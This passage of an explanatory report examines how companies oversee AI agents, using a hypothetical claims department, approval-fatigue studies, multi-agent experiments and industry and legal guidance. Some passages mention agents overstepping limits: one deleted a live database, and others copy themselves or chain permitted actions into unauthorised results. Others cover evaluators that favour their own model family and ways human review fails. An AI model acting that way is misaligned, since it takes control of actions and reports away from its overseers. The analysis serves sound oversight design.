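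The requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request may show a short command that runs a script, but not the harmful instructions inside it. A manager who sees only "retire agent 4" has the same difficulty, so the request should also show the agent's score, its open claims and whether the company can undo the action.

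Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how fatigue could make extra review counterproductive. A guard program scores 125 actions by a coding agent for risk and sends the riskier ones to a person. That person's chance of catching a dangerous action at the nth review is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 50, the 60th review is 80% reliable. Sending every action to this person lets 39% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 72% lets 22% through.

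The result depends on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. Anthropic's testers did become less reliable as requests accumulated, but they started at about 17%, far below the perfect reviewer in the model. Reducing the number of requests might therefore prevent some of the decline without making people good reviewers.

### How users extend autonomy with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops or the user interrupts.

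Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, which is consistent with that interpretation. But the rise in interruptions doesn't show that users stop the right actions. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they never liked.

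Anthropic concludes that it is too early to require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. In its view, the priority should be that people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells these agents, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports at least its argument against requiring approval for every action.

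Monitoring an agent and interrupting it when needed may not work as well outside programming. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, but a claims department may not learn that a refusal letter was wrong until the customer appeals months later, when it is too late to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift towards monitoring may be slower where checking work takes as much expertise as doing it.

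### Central coordination or free organisation?

Less autonomy can also mean that agents must work through an orchestrator instead of organising themselves. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared such arrangements in 260 experiments. Each experiment combined one model, one set of tasks and one arrangement, and all used the same tools and instructions and similar computing budgets. In one arrangement, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. In another, the agents discussed the task as equals until they agreed. In a third, they worked separately, and the system joined their results without checking them. The table compares each arrangement with a single agent.

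| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with an orchestrator | Change with agents as equals | Change with separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

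The changes are relative, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Financial analysis gained most because agents could study company filings, news and operations in parallel. In the crafting game, each step depended on the one before, and the agents used up their budget on messages about work that a single agent could do in a few moves. A fourth arrangement, which combined the orchestrator with some direct contact between agents, did about as well as the others on finance and also failed at the game.

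Central control therefore did not consistently reduce performance. It worked best for finance, while agents organised as equals did somewhat better on web research and office tasks. On a sixth set of tasks, done through typed computer commands, the orchestrator lowered success by 19.2% and separate agents raised it by 1.7%. That set and the software repair set used only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences there mean little.

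The study also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold among separate agents and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. The multi-agent systems failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. After accounting for other features of coordination, the study found no significant link between the larger figures and success, so they are weak evidence that an orchestrator's checks prevent failures.

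None of the arrangements was a test of who should control lifecycle actions, and the orchestrator was itself a model with discretion. The results are more relevant to how to divide the work. The steps within a claim depend on each other, but separate claims rarely do, so the department could give each agent whole claims instead of splitting each one among several agents. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, so today's stronger models may gain less from any multi-agent arrangement.

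### When the rule is too crude

The threshold of 70 can remove good agents even if the evaluator is fair. Suppose agent 5's work deserves a 73, and its scores vary as in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The chance that one review retires it is

Φ((70 − 73) / 5) = Φ(−0.6) ≈ 27%

The average of four independent reviews has a standard deviation of 5/√4 = 2.5, which lowers the chance to Φ(−1.2), or about 12%.

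The department scores its agents every week, so a rule that retires an agent after one score below 70 could retire agent 5 in any week. Over twelve weeks, the chance of at least one such score is 1 − 0.73^12, or about 98%. If the department instead decides every four weeks, based on the average score, it makes three decisions in that time, and the chance of retiring agent 5 falls to about 31%, which is still high for an agent that meets the standard.

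As with panels of evaluators, averaging reviews helps less if they share errors. With a correlation of 0.4 between them, four reviews are equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones, and the chance of retirement at each decision is about 21% instead of 12%. Waiting also leaves a weak agent handling claims in the meantime.

The department could soften the rule by letting a manager decide when an agent's four-week average is at least 66 but below 70. Code would still retire agents below that range and keep agents above it. With independent reviews, code would retire agent 5 in about 0.3% of decisions, and a manager would decide in about 11%. Code would still retire an agent that deserves a 62 about 95% of the time.

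More reviews do not help if the score leaves out something important. For example, an agent that handles only disputed claims may score lower because its letters are harder to write. A separate threshold for disputed claims would correct this, but every exception makes the rule longer and harder to check. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the same trade-off for approval rules, which block safe actions if their categories are too coarse and are hard to maintain if they are too fine. In Yan's experiment, participants' "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the assigned tasks required.

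### When is a gate worth its price?

A review is worth having when

chance of error × loss × share of errors caught > cost of review

The earlier comparison of reviews for pauses and deletions uses this calculation. With its invented figures, a $15 review of a permanent deletion saves $320 on average if the manager catches 80% of the mistakes. If the manager catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the review saves about $54. At 5%, the testers' rate late in a session, it saves $20, which is $5 more than it costs.

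In another example with invented figures, the orchestrator requests a subagent that reads one medical file and stops after ten minutes. If 5% of such requests are unnecessary and each unnecessary one wastes $2 of computing, a perfect reviewer would save an average of $0.10 per request. A thirty-second review by a manager costs about $0.50, so the department should allow these requests without human review.

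An automatic check could still be worthwhile. Anthropic's auto mode caught 83% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond the user's request, though this rate is rough because the sample is small. A check that caught 83% of the unnecessary subagents would save about $0.08 per request. If it cost $0.01 to run and wrongly refused 0.4% of good requests, at $5 of lost time each, it would cost about $0.03 per request in total.

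The loss stays at $2 only if the subagent can't start others. A quota on the number of subagents prevents the much larger loss that occurs when subagents keep starting more subagents, and checking the quota takes almost no resources.

Only a few actions may need time-consuming review. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, though Claude classified them. At that rate, a manager who reviewed only irreversible actions would see eight requests in every thousand and have time to read them properly.

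### Rules or judgement?

A fixed rule is predictable because it applies in the same way to the first request and the five-hundredth. The company can check it in advance by using a program to test every sequence of requests that the gate would allow, and an auditor can later establish whether each decision followed the rule.

Judgement is more useful than a fixed rule in cases that nobody foresaw. A cap that suits an ordinary storm may be much too low in the worst flood for thirty years. A rule that retires agents for low scores would retire the whole department if the evaluator had the wrong version of the policy one week. A manager would probably wonder why every score had fallen at once.

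Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, relies mostly on judgement but adds a few hard constraints. These constraints work through the model's training, not through outside software. In auto mode, a checker model similarly judges most actions case by case, but it should never approve actions in "hard deny" categories, such as sending secrets outside the company. Applying these categories depends on the model recognising what an action does.

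*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who hand over a task lose practice in it, and with it the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. This would weaken a safeguard that those who favour judgement often cite, which is that a person can step in when a model gets something wrong. The argument builds on Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which observed that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. If this applies to agents, a company that gives them more freedom today may find it harder to take that freedom back. A 2025 paper by Mitchell and others, which Anthropic cites, argues that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy.

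The 2026 paper is a position paper and does not measure how quickly people who supervise agents lose their skills. Some of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Its proposals are more moderate than a ban and include rotating supervisors, training them to notice fatigue, and preserving their skills. In the claims department, each manager could settle a few claims by hand every week.

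Mitchell et al. and Anthropic agree that repeated approval requests can make people stop paying attention. They disagree about how far companies can rely on people to monitor agents that do a growing share of the work. A coded limit on deletion avoids part of this disagreement because it holds even if the supervisor is tired or out of practice. Coded limits also suit lifecycle actions because there are few types of them and software can often check their conditions. Deciding in advance which flood claims need a specialist is harder, and mistakes there are easier to reverse.

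The company can also learn from cases its rules handle badly. If the orchestrator can object to a refusal, the refusal should stand until a manager decides. The company can then use the log to see how often managers make exceptions to each rule. If they raise the cap in eight storms out of ten, the cap is probably too low. But Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, so the company should first check whether the managers considered those requests.

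## What do current products, laboratories and rules require?

The law and the insurance company's supervisors currently leave it most of the choice between fixed rules and judgement. Industry groups and governments have published a good deal of guidance on agents, but a company can ignore it without penalty. There are fewer binding rules, and they mostly concern human oversight or the conduct of AI developers. They contain little about who evaluates an agent or who may start one.

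### A catalogue from the financial industry

FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, develops shared software and standards for financial firms. Its *Multi-Agent Reference Architecture* lists 23 controls for multi-agent systems and the threats they address. In August 2026 the document was still a development build, so its wording may change before release.

The FINOS control *Automated Evaluation Using LLM-as-a-Judge* requires agents' outputs to be "subject to automated model-based evaluation for grounding, accuracy, and policy compliance". An output is grounded if it follows from the sources the agent received. Results that breach a threshold must be sent to human supervisors and to the software that can block the agent's actions. The control doesn't specify which model may evaluate the outputs, so the claims department would comply even if agent 7's own model scored agent 7's letters.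 A generous score of 71 from that model wouldn't reach a supervisor, because it wouldn't breach the threshold.

A longer guide, FINOS's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, would do more to expose that 71. It advises firms to compare the evaluator's judgements with those of human experts, and to have people review a random sample of the work that the evaluator passed, which is where any inflated scores would be found. The guide suggests powerful general-purpose models as evaluators, but has no rule on whether the evaluator may come from the same developer as the evaluated model. The London Stock Exchange Group's *Judging AI with AI* says that the evaluator can be the same model that wrote the output. It says this to explain the technique, not to recommend the arrangement, but a reader who relies on the explanation has no reason to look for a different model.

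None of the 23 controls states who may create, delete or scale an agent. Several would still limit lifecycle actions indirectly.

| What FINOS asks for | Effect in the claims department | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software limits each agent to the tools and data its task needs | The orchestrator has no delete tool | Whether deleting agents is part of the orchestrator's task |
| Firms test agents before full use, and again after material changes | A new type of agent passes a test before it handles claims | Whether a seventeenth copy of a tested agent is a material change |
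| No agent can read or change another's state without authorisation | Agent 7 can't edit the evaluator's notes | Who may give the authorisation |
| Firms record and fix the version of each model | A supplier's update can't silently change the agents or the evaluator | Who decides to move to a new version |
| Software alerts staff to unusual spending, including runaway loops | A manager learns that subagents are multiplying | Who stops them |

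The catalogue also describes an agent registry with lifecycle management and "controlled onboarding of new agents", but FINOS lists the registry as a capability, meaning a part of the architecture that the controls protect, rather than as a control. A firm could therefore satisfy every control and still let its orchestrator decide which agents to add.

FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation* describes how agents may chain individually authorised calls into a result that nobody authorised, or get around a workflow that separates duties. This threat matters more for lifecycle actions than most of the controls do. The orchestrator that replaces all twelve claims agents through permitted starts and pauses would be an example.

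The separate FINOS *AI Governance Framework* (2026), now in its third version, calls for separation of duties across multi-agent workflows. It also recommends a hard organisation-wide spending limit that suspends AI services when it is reached. This is a hard-coded constraint on scaling, although it restricts spending rather than the number of agents. FINOS concedes that the limit is blunt, since a badly chosen one causes a complete outage. In the storm, it would stop the twelve existing agents as well as the extra ones.

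The same framework suggests that larger systems may need agents to monitor other agents, and more agents to read the logs, but it does not restrict which models the monitors run on. A firm could therefore separate the duties formally but assign them all to copies of one model, and use another copy to check the separation.

"MUST" has less force in this catalogue than in a statute. The catalogue is part of FINOS's *Common Cloud Controls*, which describes itself as an open industry standard. It binds only firms that adopt it or promise in a contract to follow it.

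### Security lists and government frameworks

OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a list of ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The last entry, ASI10 "Rogue Agents", covers misaligned behaviour, concealment and self-directed action. OWASP's example is the Replit agent that deleted a live database. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide*, the entry also includes agents that copy themselves. This makes it the closest item on the list to a rule on lifecycle actions, but it only describes a risk and does not specify who can approve a copy.

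SC Media reports that OWASP's recommended countermeasures draw on software supply chain security and include signed component lists, strict allow-lists, sandboxes, cryptographic proof of identity and kill switches. A policy gate would check the allow-list and the proof of identity before starting an agent, and the lifecycle service could use the signed list to reject an altered version. A kill switch acts only after something has gone wrong, so it would have come too late in the Replit case, where the deletion was already complete.

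Another of the ten risks, ASI09, concerns confident explanations that persuade people to approve harmful actions. This risk is a reason not to base a manager's approval on the orchestrator's own explanation of why agent 4 should be removed. None of the ten headings concerns an evaluator that favours its own model family. The list has no legal force, and OWASP describes it as peer-reviewed guidance produced with more than 100 contributors.

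Singapore's framework comes from a government but is also voluntary. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's announcement of 22 January, describes it as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. As Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) summarises it, organisations should:

- assess and bound the risks in advance
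- make people meaningfully accountable
- put technical controls and processes in place
- enable end users to act responsibly

These four aims could cover both safeguards, but they name neither. A company could limit a risk in advance by setting a quota on subagents, and make a person accountable by having a named manager sign each deletion. It could also pursue all four aims while letting an orchestrator start agents at its own discretion, provided the company had assessed that risk and someone was accountable for the results. Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* records a revision on 20 May 2026.

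Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they obtain from others. If the orchestrator deletes agent 4 and forty claims miss their deadlines, the company has to answer to those customers whether or not it followed the framework. This accountability is probably a stronger reason to install a gate than the framework itself.

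*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, describes three tiers of deployment that show where a company's own gate stops working. In the first, one organisation fully controls the deployment, as with an internal claims-processing system. In the second, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them.

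With each tier, the company has fewer of the controls. The claims department can cap its own agents at sixteen, but it can't limit how many agents a car-repair chain uses to submit invoices. The study lists agents replicating without anyone's approval as a possible system-level failure. It identifies who can act on each risk but makes no policy recommendations.

### Bank supervision

Bank supervisors in the United States have the longest experience of deciding who should check a model. Their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, covered the statistical models that banks use for tasks such as estimating credit losses. They said that validation should generally be done by people who had neither developed nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. The first safeguard is similar, except that the evaluators are models rather than people.

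On 17 April 2026 the banking agencies replaced their earlier guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who have "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and enough standing to get changes made. It also warns of conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models. However, it says the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. A reviewer in the developers' own department could therefore be acceptable if the review is good.

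The change has some merit, because an independent department that lacks the expertise to find errors is not useful, like an outside evaluator too weak to judge the agents' work. The drawback is that judging the rigour of a review takes a supervisor far more effort than checking an organisation chart to see who reports to whom.

The revised guidance does not bind banks that use agents. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative and agentic AI from its scope because these technologies are new and changing quickly.

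A second exclusion, which has received less attention, covers deterministic rule-based software. The guidance defines a model as something that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, so it leaves out software without such a theory behind it. If a bank ran the claims department, its agents and its evaluator would fall outside the guidance because they are generative AI. The rule that retires agents below 70 would generally fall outside too, because it is a simple rule. The guidance would then cover no part of the chain from letter to retirement, even though that chain decides which agents deal with customers.

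The bank would still have to govern these systems, because the agencies say its ordinary risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance omits. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. The OCC, which supervises national banks, issued its version of the guidance as *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced a plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

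Two parts of the guidance would transfer well if a bank chose to apply them. The first is to consider risk across all models together, because shared data, assumptions or methods can make several fail at once. For an evaluator, the bank would check what it shares with the agents as well as how accurate it is. The second is to compare a model's outputs with what later happened, which in the claims department would mean comparing scores with successful appeals.

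### Oversight and audits in law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not claims handling, so the claims department might not have to comply even then.

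If the department were covered, Article 14 would give a person the power to stop agent 7 or overrule its evaluator. It would not require that the evaluator run on a different model, or that software refuse the orchestrator's request for a seventeenth agent. The power to intervene helps only if the person notices a reason to use it, and Anthropic's testers seldom noticed one.

The Article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This puts the two-key principle into law, but only for what a user does with a system's output. No equivalent rule applies to deleting the system's records or starting another copy.

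Unlike Article 14, Illinois's SB 315 uses independent audits, in which an outside party checks a developer's claims about its own systems. How much independence an audit adds depends on the evidence the auditor examines. An auditor can find a biased evaluator by repeating a sample of the evaluations, but will accept the biased scores if the audit only confirms that the developer ran its evaluations on schedule.

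### Developers that evaluate their own models

AI developers increasingly use their models to assess and improve those same models. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development its Claude models lead. The estimate was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

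It is hard to say how much this affects the result. A Claude model that favours Claude's contributions would rate them too highly, and one that is too strict would rate them too low. The rise between the two months is more reliable evidence than the level in either month, because a constant bias would affect both. This is true only if the same model version rated both months with the same instructions. Comparing the model's ratings with people's ratings of the same projects would show the size of the error.

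In August 2026, Anthropic reported on its automated alignment researchers, which are agents that research how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. They raise a related problem, because a mistake common to one model family can go undetected if models from that family propose a method, run the experiment and judge the outcome.

The leading developers have also promised outside scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so for now the outside evaluators depend on the developers' continued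 consent.

An outside evaluator working on the developer's premises can see far more than one who receives a finished report, but the developer still controls which records the evaluator sees and how long it stays. Outside evaluators may also rely on AI agents, as METR did heavily when it analyzed transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, so their evaluations may still not be separate from the models being evaluated. A pledge to admit outside evaluators would be more informative if it stated whose models they may use.

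### An early limit on copying

The clearest proposed limit on lifecycle actions dates from March 2024, earlier than most of these texts. Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing that month for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their statement proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The limit covered both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

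The statement has no legal force, and it addresses the loss of control over advanced AI, not the staffing of claims departments. But unlike the later guidance, it specifies the action and who must approve it. A company could implement it directly as a policy gate that refuses every request to copy an agent unless a manager has signed it.

How the limit applies to ordinary operations is less clear. When the orchestrator starts a subagent on the same model, it creates another running copy, but the model's weights stay where they were. If this counts as copying, a person would have to approve thousands of short-lived subagents and would pay less attention to each approval. If it doesn't, an orchestrator could run any number of copies of itself without violating the limit.

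### What counts as independent, and what counts as approval?

A company that followed all this guidance would still have to define several terms itself. For example, if its contract with a software supplier says that "an independent model shall evaluate every agent", the supplier could offer a new session of the agent's own model, a related model from the same developer, or another developer's model that was trained on text from the agent's model. FINOS's provisions would allow any of these, and the bank guidance describes independence only for human reviewers.

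A rule that two models from the same developer never count as independent would be easy to check and would exclude the most obviously related pairs. But models from different developers also share many errors, and the rule would miss those. The contract could instead require the supplier to disclose training links between the models and report how often they make the same mistakes on human-scored work. Someone would still have to set the maximum acceptable overlap, and none of these texts gives a figure.

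The term "human approval" is just as ambiguous. It clearly covers a manager signing a request to create agent 13, but it could also mean that the manager once approved a sixteen-agent limit and code later created agent 13 under it, perhaps without the manager's knowledge. This general approval is probably enough for short-lived agents with few permissions. For permanent deletion, a contract should require a signature that names the agent.

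The word "delete" needs the same care, because an indefinite pause can have the same effect. A clause that requires two signatures for deletion should apply to any action that leaves the agent unable to handle claims for more than a stated number of days.
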